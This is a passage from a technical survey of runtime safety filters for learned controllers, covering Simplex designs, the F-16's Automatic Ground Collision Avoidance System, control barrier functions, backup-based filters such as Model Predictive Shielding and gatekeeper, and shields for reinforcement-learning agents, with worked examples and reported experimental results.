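With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much wider detours. Black-Box Simplex changed the aircraft's paths only as much as the 1,500-foot rule required. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

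These F-16 results assume that the aircraft behave exactly as the model predicts, and the program would also be too slow for use in flight. It simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, simulating a minute of flight for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the system chose new commands every 2 seconds. The decision module could keep using its stored plan during the delay, but the main controller would have little influence unless the program ran faster.

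### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Real F-16s have carried a relative of the Simplex architecture, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. Here the pilot takes the place of the learned controller in the designs above. Auto GCAS protects against crashes in which a pilot blacks out in a hard turn or loses track of which way is up and flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

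The backup controller always performs the same manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft until its wings are level and then pulling up at 5g. During flight, Auto GCAS keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if this manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. The manoeuvre starts if the path touches the buffered terrain, and ends as soon as the aircraft is going to clear the ground. Like Black-Box Simplex, Auto GCAS tests for recoverability by simulating the recovery, rather than using an ellipsoid calculated in advance. Engineers chose a single manoeuvre partly because they could verify it beforehand, and partly because pilots already trained to recover in the same way and trusted it.

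The system intervenes as late as it can. Hobbs and colleagues report that its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Not interfering ranks above preventing collisions because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so, which would leave them with no protection.

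To find out how late an automatic recovery should start, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the recovery starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare before the aircraft would scrape the ground, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention does not count as a nuisance. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 310 metres in that time.

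In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The most recent count of such rescues is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galaor, who heads the Israeli division of the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gave these figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would receive the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The count may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page has the same totals and refers to 2020 as a future date. On its undated page *Automatic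 Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

Counts also depend on who defines a rescue. The F-22 has a different version of the system, which the Air Force Safety Center credits with three saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Even the lowest of these figures is better evidence than a simulation can provide. Other services are adopting the system, including the US Navy, which is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

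In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A, a crewed test aircraft, according to Army Recognition. In July, the US military research agency DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 fighter in flight tests with a "human on the loop". According to Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026), a human pilot handles the take-off and can override the software. These F-16 flights reverse the roles in Auto GCAS, because the software flies the aircraft and the announced fallback is a person. Engineers cannot verify a person's reactions the way they verify a fixed manoeuvre.

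### What the default consists of

Unlike the gridworld noop, the default in a Simplex design is a policy that keeps computing new commands from the machine's state while it is in control. The pendulum's backup controller may output 3 volts and then −1 volt shortly afterwards, and holding either voltage constant would let the pole fall.

This policy is also a sound default only under certain conditions. The designers of Auto GCAS had to work out when pulling up would be worse than leaving the pilot in control. The manoeuvre does not start during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

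Finally, the guarantee covers only the hazards that the designers specified. Mehmood and colleagues' robots are allowed to coast outwards forever because the only specified hazard is a collision between two robots. If there were a wall outside the circle, a plan that counts as permanently safe could drive a robot into it. Similarly, the Auto GCAS manoeuvre avoids the ground but does not account for an aircraft overhead. Engineers developed a separate system with nine manoeuvres for avoiding collisions in the air, and then had to combine the two systems because the best way to avoid one hazard can lead into the other.

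## Braking in time: safety filters built from a backup manoeuvre

Auto GCAS waits until the last moment and then flies the whole recovery. Other safety filters act sooner, adjusting the learned controller's command just enough to keep a recovery possible. They calculate the adjustment from a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, that the machine may never carry out.

A car driving towards a wall at 20 m/s can illustrate the main designs. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 · 5) = 40 metres to stop. Its learned controller has not detected the wall and keeps commanding a constant speed.

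### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, written h, is a number that engineers compute from the state to measure the remaining safety margin. It is zero or positive in the states where the machine is allowed to be and negative in the dangerous ones. For the car, with d as the distance to the wall,

h = d − v²/(2 · 5)

h is the gap that would remain if the car braked fully from now. With a current gap of 50 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, h is 10 metres.

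The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt + α · h ≥ 0

Here α is a positive constant. More generally, it can be any strictly increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero. The condition lets the margin shrink, but ever more slowly as it gets smaller. If the margin shrinks as fast as the condition permits, it decays exponentially and never reaches zero. With α = 1 per second, a margin of 10 metres must still be at least 3.7 metres one second later.

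If the car brakes at b m/s², then dh/dt = −v + v · b/5, which is −20 + 4b at 20 m/s. At 50 metres the condition becomes −20 + 4b + 10 ≥ 0, so b must be at least 2.5 m/s². The filter therefore applies half the available braking while the car still has 10 metres to spare. A car at this speed has to start braking at 60 metres. A larger α delays the braking and makes it more abrupt. With α = 10, the car can hold its speed until it is 42 metres from the wall.

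Many commands may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's command u₀:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over all commands u within the actuators' limits, subject to dh/dt + α · h ≥ 0

For machines whose dynamics have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the condition is linear in u, so the problem is a quadratic program that a computer can solve in every control cycle. For a car with only a brake to adjust, the filter at 50 metres changes a command of zero to 2.5 m/s² of braking and leaves a command to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged. For a drone, the program finds the nearest acceptable combination of thrust and torque.

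### Why limited brakes make h hard to find

*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) points out two faults in the obvious choice for h, the distance to the wall (h₀ = d). The rate of change of h₀ is −v, so the braking command does not appear in the condition. And h₀ can be positive when no brake could prevent the collision, as with the faster cart earlier.

A candidate control barrier function h only has to separate safe starting states from dangerous ones. It is valid if, at every state with h ≥ 0, at least one command within the actuators' limits satisfies the barrier condition. Some controller can then keep the system in that set of states once it starts there.

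Subtracting the stopping distance makes h valid for the car, but most machines have no such formula. The standard numerical method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes the states from which a controller can avoid danger. According to Chen and colleagues, it typically cannot handle more than four state variables, and the quadrotor described earlier has fourteen. Some engineers avoid the problem by assuming unlimited force or a controller that sets the velocity directly, which is equivalent because changing velocity instantly takes infinite force. These assumptions may do little harm at low speed, but they fail for fast machines.

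Many engineers use a candidate h that nobody has proved valid. Freire and Nicotra (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy*, call the systematic design of a valid h an open problem. They report that practitioners often tune a candidate until it performs well and add slack variables, which let the program relax the safety condition when it would otherwise have no solution. Such a filter may work in every test, but it has no safety guarantee.

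### Backup CBF: a margin from a manoeuvre

Backup CBF (for "control barrier function") solves this problem with a backup controller and a backup set, a small set that is invariant under that controller. For the car, these are full braking and the stationary states short of the wall. Engineers can often find a small invariant set by hand even when they can't find the largest one. The method then enlarges the backup set to the recoverable set, limited to states from which the manoeuvre finishes within a time T.

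Let φ(τ, x) be the state that the machine would reach if it started in state x and the backup controller ran for τ seconds. The barrier function is

h(x) = min { smallest value of h_C(φ(τ, x)) for τ from 0 to T ; h_S(φ(T, x)) }

The function h_C measures the distance to the nearest constraint violation, and h_S measures how far inside the backup set the manoeuvre ends. So h is the smallest margin along the simulated manoeuvre. For the car, the margin is smallest when it stops, where it equals d − v²/10. Chen and colleagues show that the stopping-distance formula is exactly the Backup CBF for full braking.

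The horizon T has to be long enough for the manoeuvre to finish. The car needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s. With a horizon of three seconds, the filter would treat the car as unrecoverable even on an empty road.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the quadratic program has a solution whenever h is zero or positive, because the backup controller's own command satisfies the condition. If the car brakes fully, it follows the trajectory the filter just simulated, so its predicted stopping point stays the same and the margin does not shrink.

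The machine does not have to use that command, though. *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, a comparative review by Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), explains that Backup CBF uses the backup controller only to construct the constraints, and the machine carries out the solution of the quadratic program. The default in this design is therefore a hypothetical trajectory. Suppose the filter, with α = 1, begins to slow the car at 60 metres and the learned controller never brakes. Five seconds later, the car is about 25 centimetres from the wall and moving at about 1 m/s, and its braking has peaked at about 4.7 m/s². The car never braked fully, although full braking was available throughout and determined every command.

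The filter has to compute the trajectory that the manoeuvre would follow and how a small change in the present state would alter each later point on it. For a machine with n state variables, this means solving n + n² differential equations in every cycle, or 42 for a drone model with six variables. The filter then imposes the condition at a finite number of moments along the trajectory.

Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints*, object that a longer or finer simulation adds constraints, which together can rule out safe commands. They replace the minimum in the formula with a smooth approximation that never exceeds it, which leaves a single constraint. Their filter also measures how close the quadratic program is to having no solution. As that measure or the safety margin runs low, the filter gradually blends in the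 backup controller's command until the backup controller has full control and carries out the manoeuvre that had only been simulated.

### Model Predictive Shielding and gatekeeper

Model Predictive Shielding (MPS) makes a simpler decision. Bastani (2019), who introduced it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, wanted to run learned policies in places that nobody had analysed in advance. In each control cycle, the program

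1. simulates one time step under the learned controller
2. simulates the backup controller from the resulting state, for up to N steps
3. runs the learned controller's command if the simulation reaches an invariant set without leaving the safe set, and otherwise runs the backup controller's command.

The switching resembles a Simplex design, and the program tests recoverability by simulation, as Auto GCAS does. If the check runs out of time, the program can treat the state as unrecoverable and use the backup.

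With a time step of 0.1 seconds, the car travels 2 metres before the simulated braking begins. The check therefore succeeds if the wall is at least 42 metres away, and the filter leaves the command unchanged. If the wall is closer, the car brakes fully.

The learned controller regains control as soon as the check succeeds again. If full braking begins 41.5 metres from the wall, the car has 1.5 metres to spare and keeps that margin while it brakes. Once it has slowed to 15 m/s, another 0.1 seconds at constant speed would cover exactly 1.5 metres, so the learned controller gets one more step before the brakes come on again.

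Bastani's backup controller has two parts. The first drives the robot to a safe equilibrium, where it can stay at rest, and the second holds it there. The equilibrium might be standing upright for a walking robot or hovering for a quadcopter. With only the second part, every state outside equilibrium would count as unrecoverable and the robot would never move. The first part can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the program checks each manoeuvre before relying on it, as the decision module in Black-Box Simplex does.

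gatekeeper, which its developers write without a capital, uses the same simulation but searches for the best time to switch. A candidate trajectory follows the learned controller for a time T_S and then the backup controller. It is valid if it stays in the safe set throughout and ends in the backup set. MPS tests only one value of T_S, the next time step. gatekeeper tests many values up to a limit and keeps the longest valid one. The learned controller runs while that time is above zero. The program can count the time down between searches, and if no later search extends it, the backup takes over when it runs out.

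Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, stress that the method only simulates trajectories forward, rather than solving an optimisation problem that might fail without warning.

The table compares the three filters when the car is still travelling at 20 m/s at each distance. The backup CBF uses α = 1, and the other two use time steps of 0.1 seconds.

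| Distance to the wall | Least braking under Backup CBF | Model Predictive Shielding | Longest time gatekeeper allows before braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0 | learned command | 1.0 s |
| 50 m | 2.5 m/s² | learned command | 0.5 s |
| 42 m | 4.5 m/s² | learned command | 0.1 s |
| 41 m | 4.75 m/s² | full braking | 0 (full braking) |
| 40 m | 5 m/s² | full braking | 0 (full braking) |

Passengers would probably prefer Backup CBF, which brakes progressively. MPS and gatekeeper intervene later and then brake as hard as the car can. These two intervene at the same point because waiting to brake never helps when the obstacle is a wall. They differ only when the backup manoeuvre is unsafe now but will be safe later.

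### Judging a controller by its backup

Kim and colleagues compare the filters by the set of states in which each one leaves the main controller's command unchanged. They prove that gatekeeper leaves the command unchanged in every state where MPS does, because the single switching time that MPS tests is among those that gatekeeper searches.

A second theorem covers Backup CBF. If this filter is inactive in a state and in all nearby recoverable states, gatekeeper accepts that state too. The main controller can then run briefly without leaving the recoverable set, and the backup works from wherever the system ends up. States on the edge of the inactive region can be exceptions.

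The second theorem also assumes that gatekeeper can try any switching time. Real programs try only a limited number, so the theorem's conclusion may not hold for them. If the car's gatekeeper works in steps of 0.1 seconds, it brakes at any distance under 42 metres, whereas Backup CBF with α = 20 does not change the command until 41 metres.

These theorems support a criticism that Kim and colleagues call "safety evaluation on backup". Backup CBF and MPS test whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed if it began now or a moment from now, not whether the main controller would stay safe if it carried on. A filter can therefore override a main controller that would have stayed safe, only because the backup would have failed. The inaction rollouts used for impact penalties have a similar flaw, since they evaluate an action by what would follow if the agent then stopped acting.

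In the first of Kim and colleagues' three simulations, a robot moves on a plane and can accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² in each direction. This model is called a double integrator because the commanded acceleration is integrated once to give velocity and again to give position. The robot must avoid a disc in the middle. Its main controller follows a line 2 metres above the disc's centre, and its backup controller drives it to a line 2 metres below. When the robot is passing above the disc, the backup route can lead through it, while continuing along the upper line is safe. Kim and colleagues mapped the states that each filter accepts at a speed of 2 m/s. Backup CBF and MPS rejected many states from which the robot could safely have continued and switched to the backup controller later, whereas gatekeeper accepted them.

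The second simulation uses the same kind of robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket. An obstacle as wide as the hallway sweeps through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and reappears at the start each time it reaches the end. The main controller drives the robot toward a goal further along the hallway. The backup controller drives it back to the pocket, or keeps it at the goal if it is already there. With Backup CBF or MPS, the robot returned to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket during the obstacle's first pass and then went to the goal.

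In the third simulation, a car drives on a five-lane road. Its own lane is clear, but its backup manoeuvre is to move to an empty lane further over, and another vehicle occupies the lane between. Backup CBF and MPS make the car change lanes even though it could drive straight on.

| | Backup CBF | Model Predictive Shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: share of time the main controller's command was kept | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
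| Hallway: reached the goal | no | no | yes |
| Road: share of time the main controller's command was kept | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Hallway: average computing time | 10.33 ms | 1.31 ms | 10.86 ms |
| Road: average computing time | 27.90 ms | 2.64 ms | 3.63 ms |

Testing all the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time in the hallway to 1.30 ms, about the same as MPS's.

These figures are averages over five runs. Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the review, also helped to develop gatekeeper. The scenarios suit gatekeeper because the backup manoeuvre in each is awkward at first and easy later. The choice of backup matters at least as much as the choice of filter. If the backup in the road scenario had been to brake in the car's own clear lane, Backup CBF and MPS would probably have intervened little. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a poor backup makes all three methods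 more cautious, and that gatekeeper behaves almost like MPS if its search is too short or too coarse.

gatekeeper's advantage also has a cost. With Backup CBF and MPS, the backup manoeuvre is safe to start at every control cycle, if the model is right. With gatekeeper, a valid plan may begin with several seconds of the main controller, during which nobody has shown that switching to the backup would be safe. A robot halfway between the pocket and the goal may be too far from the pocket to get back before the obstacle returns. Its safety then depends on the main controller continuing to run, so shutting that controller off in the middle of the plan could cause the collision that the filter exists to prevent.

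Other researchers make the filters less conservative by adding more backups. Rabiee and Hoagg extend their method to several backup controllers, which can enlarge the set of states the filter accepts. Freire and Nicotra use a family of backups, each bringing the machine to rest at a different equilibrium. For a pole on a cart, these could be upright positions at different points along the track. The quadratic program adjusts the target equilibrium as well as the command, so the place where the machine would come to rest moves with it.

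### When the model is wrong

All of these filters rely on a prediction of how the car will brake, and their safety proofs apply only if the car can brake as hard as predicted. If the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A filter that assumes 5 m/s² and begins full braking at 40 metres lets the car hit the wall at about 9 m/s. Backup CBF with α = 1 begins braking at 60 metres, but too gently at first, and the car still hits the wall at about 5 m/s.

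Full braking may not be a safe manoeuvre. When one side of a car is on ice and the other is on dry asphalt, braking each side as hard as its surface allows turns the car and can make it spin. Equal braking on both sides prevents this but lengthens the stopping distance. In *Braking within Barriers*, Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025) designed a filter that allows rotation and sideways sliding within fixed limits so that the car can brake harder. They tested it on a simulated four-wheel vehicle. They also note that engineers usually choose backup controllers by physical intuition and do not always verify that the backup set is invariant. Their procedure constructs the controller and the set together, and keeps the set small enough that the controller never reaches the limits of the brakes inside it. The procedure requires the driver's steering angle to change slowly.

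An unknown force has the same effect as weak brakes. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a vehicle whose main controller accelerated at full power towards a boundary, while a disturbance added up to 8% of the acceleration its motor could produce. An ordinary Backup CBF filter let the vehicle cross the boundary. An earlier filter that allowed for the worst possible disturbance at every moment kept it safe but made it approach more slowly than necessary.

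The new filter estimates the disturbance by comparing the vehicle's measured motion with the model's prediction. It adds a proven bound on the remaining error to the safety margin, and this extra margin shrinks as the estimate improves. The vehicle stayed safe and could move faster than under the worst-case filter. When the disturbance was constant, the uncertainty eventually vanished.

Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, apply a similar idea to errors in the model. Their simulated quadrotor had to deliver a payload close to a wall without flying too low or tilting too far, and the quadrotor's mass was about 59% greater than the value in its model. The ordinary Backup CBF filter intervened late, and the quadrotor dropped below the minimum height. The new filter estimated six uncertain quantities during the flight, including mass, and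 kept the quadrotor within all the limits.

A filter can also misjudge the machine's present state, which it estimates from noisy sensors, and so start the simulated manoeuvre in the wrong place. If the backup controller ran, it would act on estimates too, adding further errors along the way. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues surround the predicted trajectory with an envelope wide enough to contain the true one, and require the whole envelope to be safe. They prove that a suitable command within the actuators' limits always exists, provided sensor noise and estimation error stay within known bounds.

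The two filters that estimate disturbances and model errors do not have this guarantee. Their extra margins shrink the set of acceptable states, and the quadratic program has no solution if the machine reaches a state where no command keeps it inside that set. In both papers, the machine then runs the backup controller, which is still safe because the machine remains in the larger recoverable set. Here the backup has to exist as a working controller and hold the machine in the backup set for every disturbance or model error that the designers allowed for.

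The 2025 paper on disturbances also simulates a quadrotor that has lost contact with its human operator. The main controller commands zero thrust and zero torque, which would let the drone fall to the ground. The backup manoeuvre is to level the drone and apply full thrust, about twice its weight. The filter altered the zero command and kept the drone above its minimum altitude, despite a disturbance that accelerated it sideways at 1 m/s² and varied in the vertical direction.

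## Shields that replace a learning agent's unsafe actions

The filters in the last section check whether one particular manoeuvre, such as braking, would still work. A shield in the original sense starts from a written safety rule instead. Before the agent starts learning, a program works out every action that leaves the rule satisfiable, and the shield blocks all the others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted this idea to agents that learn by trial and error, which would otherwise have to discover which actions are unsafe by trying them.

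The word "shield" has since come into wider use. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that roboticists often call any safety filter a shield. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct, the word can mean a controller computed from a logical rule.

### Computing a shield for a water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn which water levels keep the heating bill low. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

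The computation needs the safety rule in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment" and X means "one time step later". With steps of one second, the rule that a valve stays closed for at least three seconds after closing is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

It also needs an abstraction, a simplified model of everything the environment might do. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre leaves the tank, and between 1 and 2 litres enter if the valve is open. The abstraction leaves out the heater because the rule does not involve energy.

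A program combines the rule and the abstraction into a game between the agent, which sets the valve, and an opponent, which picks the flows within these limits. The agent wins if it never breaks the rule. The game has 602 states. 600 of them each combine a water level with the valve's recent history, one represents any violation, and one represents any behaviour that the abstraction rules out.

The program then works backwards from the violation. Suppose the valve has been open for two seconds and the tank holds 98 litres. The valve must stay open for a third second, in which the level may reach 100, so the agent can lose from this state. It can also lose from the state one second earlier, when the valve has been open for one second and the tank holds 96 litres, so it must not open a closed valve at 94 litres. The program repeats this reasoning until it finds no more losing states. The remaining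 states form the winning region, from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows an action only if every possible result is in the winning region.

| Valve | Water level | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for at least 3 seconds | 94 litres or more | Keep closed |
| Closed for at least 3 seconds | 2 to 93 litres | Keep closed or open |
| Closed for at least 3 seconds | 1 litre | Open |
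| Open for at least 3 seconds | 98 litres or more | Close |
| Open for at least 3 seconds | 4 to 97 litres | Keep open or close |
| Open for at least 3 seconds | 1 to 3 litres | Keep open |
| Changed less than 3 seconds ago | Any level in the winning region | Keep the present setting |

Alshiekh and colleagues give the limits of 93 and 4 litres. The other limits follow from the same flow rates if the level changes in whole litres.

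If the valve is closed at 95 litres and the agent chooses to open it, the shield keeps it closed. Once the level has fallen to 93 litres, the shield lets the agent open the valve. The valve then has to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, the level rises to 95, 97 and then 99 litres in that time, and the shield closes the valve at 99.

The tank has no null action either. The closest is leaving the valve as it is, which the shield usually allows, but the tank can run empty if the valve stays closed or overflow if it stays open.

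The winning region resembles a recoverable set, but it considers every strategy available to the agent instead of one backup controller. The shield therefore avoids the fault that Kim and colleagues found in Backup CBF and Model Predictive Shielding. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation, whatever the agent did next, in some environment that fits the abstraction.

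A shield is therefore stricter than necessary when its abstraction allows for behaviour that the real system never shows. If no more than 1.5 litres a second ever entered the real tank, opening the valve at 94 litres would be safe, but the shield would still forbid it. If 3 litres a second could enter, however, the shield would allow the valve to be opened at 93 litres, which could cause an overflow.

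The main limit is computation. The work grows exponentially with the number of state variables, according to *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022). Dividing each of a quadrotor's fourteen state variables into only ten levels would give the game 100 trillion states.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A "preemptive" shield gives the agent the list of allowed actions before each decision, while a "post-posed" shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any choice not on the list. Both block the same actions, but a preemptive shield requires a learning algorithm that can handle a different list at every step. A post-posed shield requires no change to the agent, so engineers can add one after training.

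Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulation. In a 9 × 9 gridworld, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for this gridworld and 0.6 seconds for a 15 × 9 gridworld with a second moving agent to avoid. Only the agents without a shield received negative rewards.

Another agent learned to drive a car around a block, moving 3 pixels at a time and turning by up to 7.5 degrees. The shield received only which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. The agent learned faster with the shield and never crashed, while without it the car was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

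The hardest task was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers. The shield prevented all violations of these two rules and left the score about the same. The agent was a neural network whose only input was the screen image, but the shield's inputs, such as depth and remaining oxygen, came directly from the simulator.

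### What replaces a rejected action

A post-posed shield needs a rule for choosing the substitute when more than one allowed action remains. The water tank has only two actions, so rejecting one leaves the other, but the gridworld robot can move in four directions and the car has eight headings. Alshiekh and colleagues formally define the substitute as an "arbitrary but fixed" allowed action. Any allowed action would be equally safe, but the rule must stay the same over time because the proof that the agent's learning converges treats the shield and the environment together as one unchanging world.

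The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked one that is allowed. In the larger gridworld, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for the rejected ones found the shortest path. Agents that submitted a single action learned a worse path.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared other substitutes on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover in place. Choosing a random allowed action gave higher rewards on average than projection, which picks the allowed action closest to the agent's choice. Projection often picks an action at the edge of the allowed set, which tends to leave fewer allowed actions at the next step. A backup controller can also take over, and this may be the only practical option when there is no time to compute the whole allowed set. The paper cites a 2023 study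 of energy systems by Ceusters and colleagues in which such a controller did better than random substitution, so the best substitute probably depends on the task.

A shield thus defines a set of permitted actions and need not specify a default. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) includes a "default policy" that is used only in states where the shield permits no action. The water tank never reaches such a state if it starts in the winning region.

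To get a default action from a shield, someone has to add a rule for choosing among the actions it permits, and different rules can lead to very different outcomes. In the tank example, closing the valve whenever the shield allows it keeps the level between 1 and 7 litres once the tank has drained. Opening the valve whenever the shield allows it keeps the level between 93 and 99 litres once the tank has filled. Both rules are safe indefinitely, but an impact penalty would treat a half-full tank as a gain of about 45 litres under the first rule and a loss of about 45 litres under the second.

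### Which action gets the credit

When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm has two actions and one reward. Suppose an agent chooses to accelerate towards a wall, the shield brakes instead, and the agent receives a point for staying on the road. The algorithm can learn from this event in several ways.

- It can credit the chosen action. The agent learns that accelerating here earns a point, which is true only while the shield is running.
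- It can credit the executed action. The agent learns that braking earns a point but learns nothing about accelerating, and may go on choosing it.
- It can penalise the chosen action, with or without crediting the executed one.

Alshiekh and colleagues always credit the executed action and consider either rewarding or punishing the rejected one. If the rejected action is rewarded, the agent's best policy may well include unsafe choices. Punishment discourages these choices but does not guarantee that they disappear. The shield therefore has to stay on after training with either method.

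Krasowski and colleagues measured the difference on their quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. Crediting the chosen action and subtracting a penalty gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions. Crediting the executed action helped when the filter used projection but hurt when the filter substituted random actions. A random substitute may be one the agent would rarely choose, and some algorithms assume that all their training data come from the agent's current policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning from the executed action, but Krasowski and colleagues recommend this only for algorithms that do not make that assumption.

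Crediting the chosen action has a further drawback when the filter uses projection. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls it "action aliasing". If a filter requires a car to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, commands to brake at 0, 1 and 2 m/s² all become 2.5 and earn the same reward, so the agent gets no sign that 2 was nearly right. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction gives it that sign, because the penalty is smallest for 2.

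Some researchers instead build the projection into the agent's network as its last layer, so that training accounts for how the filter changes each command. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing does more harm in this design, because small changes to an unsafe command may not change the filter's output, so the training algorithm has no direction for improvement. With suitable corrections, though, this design matched or beat the ordinary one on a range of tasks. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) used such a layer, built from a Backup CBF, to train a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables to fly a looping manoeuvre with no safety violations.

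In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) give the action the shield rejects a value of zero and the action executed in its place its real reward. Rewards in their convergence proof are never negative, so zero is the lowest value an action can have. They argue that treating the substitution as part of the environment is not enough while the shield is still learning. An early shield lets some unsafe actions through, and an agent that has received high rewards for them may keep proposing them.

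Könighofer and colleagues tested what happens when the shield is removed. Their agents learned a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which a player can win by eating apples or by making the other snake crash. They trained one agent without a shield and three with one, then had each play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. Two of the agents trained with a shield were also penalized 100 points for every blocked action.

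| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Loose shield and penalties | 741 | 925 |

With a shield, all four agents did about equally well. Without one, the agent that had trained unprotected was clearly the best, so switching off a shield can be more dangerous than never having had one. The penalties recovered less than half of the wins lost to strict shielding. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties came too early, for moves that might lead to a crash several steps later, and that this made the danger harder to learn than an actual crash would. Penalties did work in Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment, but a pendulum is a much simpler problem and has no opponent.

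### Shields that allow some risk

No strategy in *Snake* can guarantee avoiding a crash, because the other snake can make any move. A probabilistic shield therefore calculates, for each action, the probability of breaking the rule within the next k steps if the agent plays as safely as possible afterwards. It blocks the action if this probability is too high. The strict shield in the table blocked any action with a risk above 1%, and the loose one allowed risks of up to 50%.

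With a fixed limit of this kind, every action may be too risky in some states. The shield then allows only the safest one, which may still be dangerous. It singles out a default only in this situation. Könighofer and colleagues also describe a relative limit, which compares each action with the safest one available and so never blocks them all.

The shield built by Könighofer and colleagues calculates risks during the game, while the snake is moving to the next crossing. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, but a danger beyond the shield's lookahead can still trap the agent. Because the calculation has no guaranteed finishing time, they restrict the method to settings where the agent can do something like "waiting" until the result is ready. This allows for a service robot in a corridor but rules out a humanoid in mid-stride.

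A limit on the risk of each step does not limit the risk of a whole episode. Goodall and Belardinelli solve this with RECREG, a method that divides a total risk budget among the steps. If the budget is 5% and the episode has 100 steps, each step may use 0.05%. They compared RECREG with ProbShield, an earlier design that also divides the risk among the possible next states. Both methods had an exact model of the environment. RECREG earned more reward in all four test worlds, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a gridworld with bombs. There it kept the rule in 99.7% of episodes, against 98.5% for ProbShield and a target of 99%. In a media-streaming task, RECREG kept the rule in 95.1% of episodes, which was below the 96% target but within the margin of error.

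### Robots driven by vision-language-action models

A shield in the original sense needs a finite model of the environment and a way to read the current state. Vision-language-action models control robots in kitchens and workshops for which nobody has built such a model, and no simulator reports the state of a real kitchen as one did for *Seaquest*. Recent safeguards for these robots therefore rely on predictions and consistency checks, which give weaker guarantees.

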